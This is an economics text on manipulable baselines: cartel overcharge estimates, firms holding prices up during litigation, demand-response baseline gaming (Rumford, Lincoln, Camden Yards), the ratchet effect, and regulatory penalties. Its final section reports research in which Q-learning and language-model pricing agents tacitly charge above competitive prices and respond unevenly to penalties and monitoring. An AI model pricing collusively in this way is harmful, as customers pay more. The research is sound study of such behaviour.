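Harrington describes how the economist Douglas Bernheim, an expert in the US vitamins litigation, decided which post-cartel prices to use for each type of market. Where there were at least three suppliers, he used post-cartel prices but left out the first 12 months. For choline chloride he left out only the first three, because data were scarce. Where there were only two suppliers, he used no post-cartel prices, because two firms might easily have gone on colluding tacitly.

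Choosing data this way can itself bias the estimate. If experts discard later prices when they are high and keep them when they are low, the estimated but-for price will be too low. Harrington suggests a statistical test for whether pricing changed when the cartel ended. If it didn't, the later prices are suspect. But a change doesn't prove that the later prices are competitive, since former cartel members may have lowered them only partway to the competitive level.

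The prices of firms that never joined the cartel are also an unreliable benchmark. When the cartel raises its prices, some customers switch to outsiders, who can then charge more. Economists call this umbrella pricing. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925 earns the most by charging about 1.66. That is 19 cents above the Nash price, even though the firm is not colluding. An economist who took 1.66 as the but-for price would estimate an overcharge of about 26 cents instead of 45.

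### But-for prices for single purchases

The methods described so far estimate an average overcharge. In several recent US class actions, plaintiffs have also predicted a but-for price for each purchase, to show that the conspiracy harmed buyers throughout the class. They count a purchase as overcharged if its price was above the prediction, and often count a buyer as harmed if at least one of its purchases was overcharged.

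Gupta and Lux (2025), in *Surfacing the Hidden Assumptions of the In-Sample Prediction Method*, argue that this method is unreliable. Individual prices vary for reasons that no regression includes. More data make the estimated coefficients more precise but don't remove this variation. If there were no overcharge and each price were equally likely to be above or below its prediction, half of all purchases would still count as harmed. If the errors were also independent, a buyer with ten purchases would have a 99.9% chance of counting as harmed. Several courts have nevertheless accepted the method.

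### How large the errors are

*Cartel Overcharges* (Connor, 2014) collects 2,041 estimates of overcharges from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median is 23%, but a few very large estimates raise the mean to at least 49%. Boyer and Kotchoni analysed 1,119 cartel episodes from an earlier version of Connor's data, in which the estimates run from 0 to 1,800%. Leaving out the largest 5% reduces the mean of the positive estimates from 49% to 32%.

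Some of this spread is real, because some cartels raise prices more than others. To find out how much of it is error, Boyer and Kotchoni related the estimates to features of the cartel, such as its duration and region, and features of the study, such as its method and where it appeared. The type of publication can't have changed what customers paid, so they treated the influence of the study's features as bias and removed it. The corrected mean is 15.47% and the corrected median 16.01%.

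This correction depends on a debatable choice of which estimates to use. Boyer and Kotchoni considered estimates of up to 49% the most reliable and fitted their final regression to those, with a statistical adjustment for leaving out the rest. They then applied the result to all the cartels. The raw average in that range is only 20.5%, so much of the reduction may come from the choice of range. Excluding the higher estimates is reasonable if they are mostly mistakes, but some cartels may really have doubled their prices. Differences between studies may also reflect real differences between cartels, for instance if academics prefer to write about the most harmful ones.

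The dispute matters for fines because US sentencing guidelines assume an overcharge of 10% and add another 10% for other harm, which gives a base fine of 20% of the affected sales. Connor and Lande have argued that the assumed overcharge is much too low. Cartel Damage Claims, a company with a commercial interest in high estimates, reports in *Connor and Lande data* that Connor and Lande's 2023 update still puts the median overcharge above 20%, but collecting more raw estimates can't show whether they share a bias.

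None of these surveys can compare an estimate with the true but-for price. Chowdhury and Crede came closer in a laboratory. Students in groups of three acted as firms selling the same product, which cost 90 to supply, at prices from 90 to 102. Only the firm with the lowest price made a sale, and firms that tied shared the profit. For ten rounds the students could make a non-binding agreement to charge 102, and after that they could no longer make agreements. One version began with ten extra rounds without agreements, and Chowdhury and Crede used the prices from those rounds as the competitive benchmark.

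Across 19 cartels, estimates based only on prices from after the agreements understated the overcharge by 45% on average. Estimates based on prices from both before and after understated it by 24%. These figures are rough because the benchmark came from one version of the experiment but was used for all versions. The understatement was greater for cartels that had kept to their agreements for more rounds, so the method was least accurate for the most successful cartels. When the experimenters moved the students into new groups after the tenth round, prices collapsed.

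Any fines in the experiment were fixed amounts, so the students couldn't reduce them by keeping prices high, as real firms facing a damages claim often can.

### Prices charged during litigation

Harrington's 2004 model shows exactly when former cartel members gain by keeping prices high while a court calculates damages. There are n firms, which compete again and set their prices separately. Firm i's payoff is

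π(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) − θ · D(Pc) · [Pc − α·p̄ − (1 − α)·p₀]

The first term is the firm's current profit, which depends on its own price pᵢ and its rivals' price p₋ᵢ. The rest is the damages. Pc is the cartel price, and D(Pc) is the number of units each firm sold per period at that price. The bracket contains the estimated overcharge. The but-for price used to estimate it is a weighted average of p̄, the firms' average price during litigation, and p₀, the average price before the cartel, with a weight of α on p̄. The multiplier θ is larger when the law multiplies damages and when the cartel lasted longer relative to the litigation.

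Suppose all the firms charge the Nash price. If one of them raises its price by a cent, it loses almost no profit, because its profit peaks at the Nash price. Its price makes up 1/n of the average p̄, so the estimated but-for price rises by α/n cents and the firm's damages fall by θ · D(Pc) · α/n cents. The firm therefore keeps raising its price until the next cent would cost as much in lost profit as it saves in damages. The other firms also raise their prices, so each firm loses fewer customers, and less profit, by raising its own.

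The price does not go all the way back to the cartel level. Harrington assumes that courts give less weight to prices from the litigation period when those prices are high, and none if they are as high as the cartel price. A firm at the cartel price would then gain from a small cut, which would increase its profit and give the later prices some weight again. Harrington's theorem states that, for any two values of the multiplier θ,

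cartel price > litigation price with the higher θ > litigation price with the lower θ > Nash price

The firms don't need to coordinate for this to happen. The model assumes that their prices during litigation don't affect whether the court finds them guilty. If high prices made a guilty verdict more likely, the firms would also have a reason to lower their prices.

For his simulations Harrington fixed α and used a specific demand curve. When the products are fairly similar and cost 10 to make, the formula for the increase comes to

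litigation price − Nash price = (αθ/n) · (100 − Pc)/(9n − 7)

He treats αθ = 3 as moderate damages. This value corresponds to a cartel that lasted six times as long as the litigation, with damages equal to the overcharge and half the weight on later prices. With two firms, the cartel price is 40.62 and the formula gives (3/2) · 59.38/11, or 8.10, which is 45% of the Nash price of 18.18.

Harrington reports this percentage as the bias in the estimated but-for price, but it equals the bias only if the estimate uses later prices alone. The last column of the table shows how much an estimate understates the overcharge when it gives later prices half the weight.

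| Firms | Nash price | Cartel price | Price during litigation | Excess over Nash price | Understatement of the overcharge at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.18 | 40.62 | 26.28 | 45% | 18% |
| 4 | 13.10 | 25.68 | 15.03 | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | 11.38 | 17.87 | 11.86 | 4% | 4% |

Higher stakes widen the gap between the price during litigation and the Nash price. With two firms and αθ = 6, the price during litigation is 89% above the Nash price. The gap is also wider when products are less similar, because a firm that raises its price loses fewer customers. With four firms and αθ = 3, less similar products increase the gap from 15% to 25%.

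A long cartel increases the bias in two ways. The firms owe damages on more units, so they gain more from each cent they add to the estimate. Pre-cartel records are also older, so economists are likely to give more weight to prices from after the cartel. Economists could remove the incentive to inflate the estimate by excluding these later prices, or by excluding each firm's own prices from the benchmark used against it, but either change can make the estimate less accurate.

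### The graphite electrode cartel

Harrington developed the model partly to explain prices after the graphite electrode cartel, whose members made 94% of US sales when it began. The peak price of $1.56 a pound comes from court documents. The annual reports of UCAR, one of the producers, give lower figures because they are yearly averages: $1.44 in 1996, $1.42 in 1997, $1.37 in 1998 and $1.21 in 1999, two years after the cartel ended.

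The estimated overcharge depends heavily on the benchmark. Ignoring changes in cost, the overcharge in 1996 was 44 cents a pound if the competitive price was the $1.00 charged before the cartel, and 23 cents if it was $1.21.

Harrington doubts that higher costs explain the gap between those two benchmarks. From 1992 to the end of 1999, wages in the metals industry rose by 25%, but the price of electricity hardly changed and petroleum coke, a main ingredient, became much cheaper. He had no prices for coal tar pitch, another main ingredient.

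He considers two explanations besides litigation. The producers may have continued to collude tacitly, or competition may have been unusually fierce before the cartel, in which case $1.00 was below the normal price. He argues that the litigation theory fits the gradual decline better, because firms have less reason to keep prices high as they settle claims. UCAR settled with the US authorities in 1998, the Canadian authorities in 1999 and the European Union in 2001. But tacit collusion that slowly broke down would also produce a gradual decline.

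### Evidence from other cartels

Erutku (2012), in *Testing post-cartel pricing during litigation*, tested the theory on a gasoline cartel in Quebec and found some support for it. The fall in Sherbrooke's price after the investigation became public is consistent with the theory, which predicts a price below the cartel's but above the competitive one. If the gas stations did hold prices up during litigation, the estimated overcharge of 1.75 cents a litre is too low.

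Prices have moved in different ways after other investigations. *The Impact of Cartel Dissolution on Prices* (Turner, 2023) cites a study of 25 cartels in which prices typically rose in the four years after an indictment. Prices in a Swiss road-surfacing cartel fell after detection but began to rise again a few years later. Some vitamin prices returned to their earlier level, while others stayed at the cartel level.

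Turner's own study examines airlines that colluded on fuel surcharges for air cargo. US and European authorities raided their offices in February 2006. Turner collected surcharges from 41 airlines for 2002 to 2013 and compared them before and after the raids, allowing for the price of jet fuel. Surcharges were 17.8 cents per kilogram higher after the raids than during the cartel. That is a large increase, since many of the airlines were charging about 50 cents or euro cents in the days after the raids.

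The cartel had used a formula that tied the surcharge to the price of jet fuel, and surcharges continued to follow that formula closely after the raids. Turner therefore considers tacit collusion the most likely explanation. The airlines also had the motive that Harrington describes, because experts for the cargo buyers used post-raid prices to estimate the but-for price. Turner could not test the two explanations separately because the damages claims lasted many years and there were no surcharge data from after they ended. Some models in the US litigation showed no overcharge.

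## Baselines computed from a party's own past behaviour

Customers in electricity demand response programmes can influence their baseline in advance, whereas former cartel members influence theirs after the fact. These programmes pay customers to use less electricity during events, which are hours when demand is high or power is expensive. A meter records what a customer uses during an event, but the utility or grid operator has to estimate what the customer would have used otherwise, usually from the customer's own consumption on recent days without events.

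If x is consumption during the event, b̂ the estimated baseline and p the payment per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the customer receives

payment = p · (b̂ − x) = −p · (x − b̂)

Paying a customer p for every kWh below the baseline creates the same incentives as charging it p for every kWh above the baseline. Under either scheme, the customer gains p if it uses one kWh less during the event or if its baseline is one kWh higher. Suppose the baseline is 10 kWh and the payment is $1.25 per kWh. A customer who uses 8 kWh receives $2.50. It would end up with the same amount if the utility gave it $12.50 in advance and charged it $1.25 for each kWh it used. In practice, many programmes are one-sided and don't charge customers who use more than their baseline.

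### The averaging formula

The usual baseline is an average over the last N days without events, for the same hours of the day:

b̂ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N

The average excludes event days, because otherwise a customer who cut its consumption during one event would have a lower baseline for the next.

Suppose N is 10 and electricity costs $0.15 per kWh. A customer who uses one extra kWh on each of the ten days spends $1.50 and raises its baseline by 1 kWh. If two events follow and the programme pays $1.25 per kWh in each, the higher baseline earns the customer $2.50. The customer gains $1 without reducing its consumption in either event. If only one event follows, it loses 25 cents.

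This example treats the extra electricity as wasted, but a customer usually gets something for it, such as a cooler office. The first small increase leaves the customer almost no worse off, because it was already using electricity up to the point where a little more was barely worth the price. The same reasoning explains why the firms in Harrington's litigation model raise their prices at least slightly.

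Many programmes average only the days with the highest consumption, because events tend to fall on days of high demand. *Money for Nothing?* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) describes the rule at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, which averaged the four highest-consumption days of the five most recent weekdays without events. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, offers a baseline that averages the highest five of ten days. Averaging only the highest days makes the baseline cheaper to inflate. If the customer in the example normally uses the same amount every day, it needs to add a kWh on only five of the ten days, which costs 75 cents instead of $1.50.

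### When inflating the baseline pays

Real customers don't know how many events will follow. Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, model a customer who knows only the probability of an event on each day. They use dynamic programming, working backward from the last day of the season to compute the customer's best choice for every possible baseline, counting both the immediate cost and the effect on later payments.

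When the baseline is a plain average and the payment can go negative, the answer is simple. On a day without an event, one extra kWh is worth

M · p/N

where M is the expected number of future events whose baseline will include that day. The customer increases its consumption as long as this amount is more than the extra kWh costs. In the example above, M is 2, so an extra kWh is worth 2 · 1.25/10, or 25 cents, and costs 15.

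Averaging over more days does not weaken the incentive if every day has the same probability q of an event and the end of the season is far off. Each day has less weight in a longer average, but it also stays in the average for more events. Under these conditions, M is N · q/(1 − q), so the N cancels and an extra kWh is worth p · q/(1 − q) however long the average is.

Ellman and Xiao apply the model to hypothetical customers in a programme like one that Consolidated Edison runs. The programme pays $3 per kWh and has about three events in a 150-day summer season. The chance of an event on a given day, q, is therefore about 0.02, and an extra kWh is worth about 6 cents. The simulated customer can use a battery to shift 1 kWh into the baseline hours for 2 cents, and can use another kWh by running appliances for 20 cents. It therefore inflates its baseline with the battery but doesn't run the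 appliances. If it can foresee two consecutive days that each have a 50% chance of an event, an extra kWh just beforehand is worth about 60 cents under a five-day average, so it runs the appliances too.

The table gives whole-season results from Ellman and Xiao's *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, an earlier version of the work. The baseline here is the average of the highest five of ten days.

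| Simulated customer | Real reduction (kWh) | Measured reduction (kWh) | Payments | Gain after costs | Payment per kWh really saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot inflate its baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 | $18.00 | $11.90 | $3.00 |
| Can inflate it, no forecast of events | 6.0 | 9.0 | $27.00 | $19.40 | $4.50 |
| Can inflate it, foresees two likely event days | 6.0 | 10.1 | $30.30 | $21.80 | $5.10 |

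The real reduction is the same in all three rows because event days don't enter later baselines, so the customer has no reason to cut its usage any less on those days. The utility gets the reduction it wanted but pays 50% to 70% more for it, and demand on ordinary days goes up.

Charging customers who exceed their baseline can lower or raise what a utility pays for each kWh really saved. Ellman and Xiao simulated customers whose normal consumption varied so much from day to day that they were often above their baselines. With a cheap battery, the utility paid $5.20 per kWh really saved under a one-sided rule and $4.40 when it also charged for excess consumption. With a less efficient battery, it paid $3.00 under the one-sided rule and $4.40 with charges. In that case the one-sided rule made inflating the baseline unprofitable, but it also cut the real reduction from 6.0 to 2.9 kWh.

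A customer can profit without accurate forecasts. When Ellman and Xiao gave it temperature forecasts with typical errors of five degrees, it still gained about 90% of what it could have by knowing the true probabilities. These results show that the incentive exists under realistic rules, but not that Consolidated Edison's customers act on it.

### Experienced participants in Philadelphia

Chen and Kleit looked for manipulation in records from the Philadelphia area, part of PJM's grid. They had data on 71 participants, mostly colleges, hospitals and businesses, from January 2010 to August 2011. The records cover about 25,700 hours in which a participant had an offer accepted and claimed a reduction.

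A participant can profit from a wrong baseline without using any extra electricity. Chen and Kleit give the example of a factory that makes steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, using 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour, and assembles ships for the rest of the week, using 60. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from Monday and Tuesday. The grid operator then pays it for a reduction of 40 MWh an hour, even though the factory is only following its normal schedule.

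They first tested whether baselines rose with experience, measured by the hours a participant had already taken part. When they compared each participant with itself over time, another 1,000 hours of experience was associated with a baseline 893 kWh higher, about 8% of the average baseline. A regression that also compares different participants gives a figure ten times as large, probably because big consumers took part more often.

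These customers gained experience over time, so the same pattern would appear if their normal consumption had grown. Chen and Kleit reply that the average baseline rose by 15% while peak demand in the area rose by only 1% to 2%. But many small participants left during the first winter, which may account for part of the 15%.

Chen and Kleit's second test examined which days participants made offers on. When a cool day follows several hot ones, a baseline taken from the hot days is too high. The price of electricity is also low, so a participant who responds to prices has little reason to offer a reduction. Inexperienced participants tended to avoid such days, but this tendency weakened and then reversed with experience. One of the paper's three models of the decision to make an offer puts the turning point at about 500 hours, or roughly 40 event days. The same calculation with the coefficients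 of the other two gives 12 to 14 hours, so the timing is very uncertain, although the direction is the same in all three.

The evidence is indirect because Chen and Kleit had no data on consumption outside events, so they could not see whether anyone had raised it on baseline days. Experienced participants also claimed larger percentage reductions, but they could have learned either to inflate their baselines or to save more electricity. The results on cool days are harder to explain without baseline inflation, though participants might have learned that cutting back is easier in mild weather.

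### The Maine paper mills

The clearest evidence comes from investigations by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. Two involved paper mills in Maine that in July 2007 joined a programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator.

A new participant's baseline for each hour was its average consumption from the grid in that hour over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily with the latest consumption, but skipped any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to reduce. A participant whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely. The minimum offer price was $50 per MWh, and the market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted almost every offer made at that minimum.

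The Rumford mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally generated almost all of it on site. Richard Silkman, a consultant at Competitive Energy Services, proposed that the mill run its generator at a lower level while the operator measured its baseline. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consulting firm describes the meter readings for the five measurement days. Each day, the mill's purchases from the grid rose to between 30 and 45 MW shortly before the measured hours began at 7 a.m., then fell back to between 5 and 10 MW when those hours ended at 6 p.m.

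Silkman and the mill expected to spend about $120,000 on the extra electricity and recover it within a week. The mill then went back to running its generator as usual and offered a reduction at the minimum price on almost every working day. On the first day, ISO New England paid $36,193 for a reduction, although the mill was only operating normally. By February 2008, ISO New England had paid $3.34 million. Rumford received 85% of this, the company that had enrolled it received 10%, and the consulting firm received 5%.

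The Lincoln mill did the same on a smaller scale. It ran a generator 3 MW below its usual level during the baseline hours, which cost about $10,000, and received $379,016 over the following six months. It also confirmed with the company that had enrolled it that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. The operator did not accept its offers on seven days, mostly because Lincoln had missed the deadline, so the baseline adjusted several times and fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW. The mill normally drew about 16 MW from the grid, so without the freeze most of the inflation would probably have disappeared within weeks.

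In February 2008 ISO New England proposed tying the minimum offer price to fuel costs, and the minimum rose from $50 to $121. Offers at the new minimum would often be rejected, and each rejection would let the baseline adjust.

FERC's enforcement staff accused both mills, the consulting firm and Silkman of fraud in 2012. The cases then took different paths.

- Rumford settled before the Commission had ruled on its conduct. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), it admitted that it had lowered its generation during the baseline days and had never reduced its consumption in return for the payments. It neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to a penalty of $10 million and to return its $2.84 million, but it was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3.04 million for both.
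- Lincoln contested the accusation and lost before the Commission. In FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the mill, the Commission found that it had committed fraud, imposed a penalty of $5 million and ordered it to return the $379,016. When Lincoln did not pay, the Commission went to a federal court in Massachusetts. In April 2016 that court refused to dismiss the case and transferred it to Maine. By then Lincoln was selling off its assets in bankruptcy, and the two sides settled. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln admitted the facts without admitting or denying fraud. FERC received claims for the full amounts against the bankrupt company, with no certainty about how much it would collect.
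- The Commission also found in 2013 that the consulting firm had committed fraud. It imposed a penalty of $7.5 million and ordered the firm to return $166,841. It dealt with Silkman in a separate order. Both cases ended in a settlement in November 2020. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* (2020) lists penalties of $708,159 for the firm and $600,000 for Silkman, along with the return of the $166,841. The total is $1,475,000, which they agreed to pay over seven years, according to Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020).

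All four cases therefore ended in settlements, and the findings of fraud against Lincoln and the consulting firm are the Commission's own.

The consulting firm argued that no one could say what Rumford's normal baseline was. This was a real difficulty, because the mill's trade with the grid changed from hour to hour with fuel and electricity prices. The firm also argued that no rule prohibited a participant from lowering its own generation while the operator measured its baseline. Lincoln argued that its generator was old and unreliable, so its consumption without the generator was a reasonable forecast.

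The Commission replied that participants only had to operate as they routinely would, and that fraud doesn't require the breach of a specific rule. It could find fraud without an exact figure for the true baseline, because each mill had bought electricity that it could have produced more cheaply itself, and only during the hours used to set its baseline. A customer who merely chose convenient days for its offers, like the factory in Chen and Kleit's example, would leave much weaker evidence.

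### Stadium lights at Camden Yards

A shorter baseline period can make manipulation cheaper. One PJM programme paid customers for agreeing to use less electricity during emergency events. One available method measured a customer's reduction by comparing its consumption during the event with its consumption in the two hours before. PJM announced some events two hours ahead, so a customer could inflate its baseline once it knew an event would happen.

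On September 24, 2010, PJM declared an emergency that was to start two hours later. Witnesses reported that the lights then came on at Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' stadium, although the team had no game there that day. The Maryland Stadium Authority (MSA), which runs the stadium, took part through the company Enerwise Global Technologies. MSA staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything that [MSA] could" before events.

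According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, enforcement staff determined that Enerwise gave this instruction in May 2009, and that the authority therefore appeared to make larger reductions than it really made in a test that August and in three emergencies in 2010. PJM noticed the irregular readings, and neither Enerwise nor the authority was paid for 2010 based on the extra consumption. The authority otherwise met its commitments in those three emergencies.

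Enerwise accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. It agreed to pay a penalty of $780,000, spend $500,000 on better metering and controls for customers, and give up $20,726 in profits. Those profits came from a separate problem, which was that Enerwise had registered the stadium for a reduction that required two backup generators to run together, and they couldn't do so reliably.

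### The ratchet effect

Demand response programmes leave event days out of the baseline, so customers who save electricity on those days don't face a harder target later. Many other targets lack this protection. If a factory's output this year determines its target for next year, producing more now raises the next target, which gives the manager a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

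Weitzman's 1980 paper gives the standard theory. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of B for each unit of output above the target, and each year the target moves a fraction μ of the way toward the output just achieved. An extra unit this year earns B now but raises every later target a little. If the interest rate is r, the extra unit is worth only

B · r/(r + μ)

Suppose the bonus is $6 per unit, the interest rate is 10%, and the target moves halfway towards actual output each year. An extra unit earns the manager $6 immediately, then costs $3 next year, $1.50 the year after, and so on. Those losses are worth $5 today, so the net reward is $1. If the extra unit takes effort that the manager values at $2, the manager won't produce it, even though the bonus is three times as large. As with other baselines that follow past conduct, the effect is stronger for a more patient manager.

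The paper mills distorted their behaviour for five days and then operated normally. But under a ratcheting target, the same output earns the bonus and sets the next target, so holding back continues every year and weakens the incentive the bonus was meant to provide.

The theory also predicts that a party who won't face the later targets has no reason to hold back. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this prediction to look for the ratchet effect in North Carolina, where the state judged schools by how much their pupils improved on their earlier test scores. High fifth-grade scores raise a school's own later targets if it continues to eighth grade, but if it ends with fifth grade, they raise the targets of whichever school the pupils attend next. Macartney compared schools with different grade ranges, found evidence of the ratchet effect, and attributed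 it mainly to teachers' effort.

The surveys of managers mentioned earlier found that the effect doesn't appear everywhere that targets follow past results. An employer can avoid the harm by promising not to use everything a good year reveals, if managers believe the promise.

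## Pricing agents penalised for charging more than a benchmark

Simulations use the exact Nash price, so they can show how well a penalty on high prices works when the baseline is right.

### Prices above Nash without instructions to collude

Several kinds of program charge more than the Nash price in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues used. For *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in that market. Their average price was about 1.78, which is about two thirds of the way from the Nash price (1.473) to the monopoly price (1.925).

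Q-learning needs about a million rounds to reach collusive prices, which would take 114 years if prices changed once an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic agents, which learn faster because each observation also updates their estimates for nearby prices. After 50,000 rounds, or about six years at the same pace, their profits averaged roughly 30% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

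Language models can price collusively without any training in the market. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model were told to maximise profit. Over 300 rounds they charged 1.669 on average, with a collusion index of 0.442 computed from profits. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the index fell to 0.188 but the average price rose to 1.900. The agents priced so badly that they earned less while customers paid more, so a lower profit index doesn't always mean that customers are better off. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

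### The dispute over learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price, and both prices then returned to their old level. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern but dispute the interpretation. When they forced an agent to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival still responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, play led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. The forced one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation, which could last many rounds, raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations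 that would raise their profits.

Frick finds more evidence of punishment. In 36% of tests, the rival's response made a one-round deviation unprofitable, and where the deviation was profitable, the gain was usually no more than 1%. However, these tests cover only one-round deviations, which were also mostly unprofitable for the Q-learning pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether agents that use neural networks, as Frick's do, would pass the longer test.

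*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that high prices can last without punishment among Q-learning agents whose tables start with a zero in every cell. If the agents happen to charge the high price throughout their experimentation, the cells for undercutting still contain zero when it ends. The high price then looks best, and the agents keep charging it forever. This happens with positive probability, though the proof gives only a lower bound. The same argument works for the competitive price, as long as it yields a profit.

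The dispute affects what a penalty has to do. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, the penalty must make collusion less attractive compared with undercutting. If the agents have never learned that undercutting is profitable, a penalty can also work by changing what they experience while they learn.

### A penalty that uses the exact Nash price

Garra tested a penalty on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents over 300 rounds and measured prices in the last 50. Each agent received one of two prompts, both with instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The profit prompt also included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The prompts came from an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and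 Shorrer, in which GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt often earned close to monopoly profits. The DeepSeek agents charged less than the GPT-4 agents but responded to the prompts in the same way.

The penalty in round t is φₜ · Xₜ, where φₜ is the probability of detection and Xₜ is the firm's running total of overcharges:

Xₜ = 0.9 · Xₜ₋₁ + 0.15 · max(0, pₜ − 1.473) · qₜ

Here pₜ is the firm's price and qₜ the number of units it sold. The detection probability is zero for the first 24 rounds. After that it is

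φₜ = 0.02 + 0.8 · max(0, z̄ₜ − 0.2) + 0.5 · max(0, zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

up to a maximum of 1. The collusion index zₜ is computed from the two firms' average price, and z̄ₜ is its average over 25 rounds. The last term raises the probability after a sudden price increase. Garra subtracted the expected penalty every round instead of drawing fines at random.

The formula measures each overcharge against the exact Nash price and uses both the Nash and monopoly prices to set the probability of detection, but no real regulator has these figures.

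Garra compared this penalty with no regulation and with a prompt warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Each combination of prompt and treatment had seven runs.

| Treatment | Average price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Runs above Nash, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
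| Warning only | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |

The penalty brought the average price under the profit prompt to within 2.5% of the Nash price, although nobody had told the agents about it. (Garra also searched their plans for signs that they had noticed the regulator.)

The formula still leaves some overpricing profitable. Suppose both firms hold their price at 1.73. The detection probability settles at about 0.32 and the running total at about 16.5, so each firm loses 5.2 of its 31.2 in profit and keeps 26.0, more than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price. The best steady price for the two firms together is about 1.65, where each keeps 26.9, compared with 17.4 at the monopoly price.

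Two firms that knew the formula and trusted each other would therefore settle on a price near 1.65, with an index of about 0.39. The language models ended up much lower. One possible reason is that, under the penalty, each firm can gain at most 4.6 per round from joint overpricing, down from 11.4, so it has less to lose from a price war. The extra charge after a price increase may also have discouraged the agents from raising prices at all.

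The runs also differed from one another, which the average of 0.080 does not show. Under the profit prompt, penalties took 4.74% of gross profit in the last 50 rounds. If every run had held a steady price of 1.508, penalties would have taken about 0.2%. Some runs must therefore have stayed well above the Nash price while others fell below it.

With seven runs per condition, the ranking of the treatments is uncertain. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts within each treatment, not the penalty with the warning. Six of seven runs ended above Nash with the warning and three of seven with the penalty. If the two treatments were equally effective, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time.

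Fines don't always have this effect. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the language model acted as a "Warden" and decided how much to fine the firms. The profit index fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, well within the margin of error. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, about the same as in Garra's experiment, so their size alone doesn't explain the difference. Garra's penalty follows a fixed rule, rising as prices go further above the Nash price, which may make it easier to learn from, but the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

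### When the market changes and the benchmark does not

A correct benchmark can go out of date. When the third seller joins Garra's market, the Nash price for the two agents falls from 1.473 to 1.389, so the old benchmark is about 6% too high.

This 6% error would matter more in Garra's penalty formula than it might seem, because the third seller also lowers the two agents' monopoly price to 1.563. At the old Nash price of 1.473, the agents would pay no penalty, although their price would be almost halfway from the new Nash price to the new monopoly price. Even at the new monopoly price, they would score just under 0.2 on the old scale. If they kept their prices steady, the detection probability would stay at 2%, and they would lose about half a percent of their profit to the penalty.

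Garra did not test the penalty in the treatment with a third seller. The agents there charged 1.325 on average under the profit prompt and 1.290 under the undercutting prompt, and all 14 runs ended below the new Nash price. An outdated benchmark would have done no harm in that treatment, because the agents weren't overcharging.

The benchmark can also become too low. If unit cost rose from 1.00 to 1.10 in the original two-firm market, the Nash price would rise to 1.563, and 9 cents of that competitive price would be an overcharge relative to the old benchmark. Garra's formula would impose almost no penalty, because the detection probability starts to climb only when the index passes 0.2. But 1.563 is also the monopoly price in the market with a third seller. A regulator who sees a price of 1.563 and knows only the old benchmark can't tell whether the firms are colluding or facing higher costs.

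None of these experiments deliberately gave the regulator a wrong benchmark, so they don't measure how much of an error language-model agents would pass on to customers. A direct test would be to repeat Garra's penalty with a benchmark of 1.55 and check whether prices settle near it. One hint that they might is that, under the penalty, the most distinctive theme in the notes of agents with the profit prompt was keeping prices stable around $1.47, though competition alone would also lead to that price.

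### A penalty for charging more than the market average

A regulator could avoid computing the Nash price by comparing each firm with the market. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, propose subtracting

ρ · max(p − p̄, 0)

from a firm's reward, where p is its price, p̄ is the average price of all firms in the market including its own, and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the penalty. This baseline is endogenous, and firms that raise their prices together raise it by the same amount. If they all charge the monopoly price, none of them is above the average and none of them pays.

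With two firms, the average lies halfway between their prices, so firm 1 pays

(ρ/2) · max(p₁ − p₂, 0)

Now suppose that the firms play a single round and both start at the same price p. Let m(p) be the extra profit, before any penalty, that a firm gains per unit of price by raising its own price slightly. This is positive below the Nash price, zero at it and negative above it. A firm that raises its price gains m(p) but pays ρ/2, while a firm that lowers its price pays no penalty. Neither firm wants to move if

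0 ≤ m(p) ≤ ρ/2

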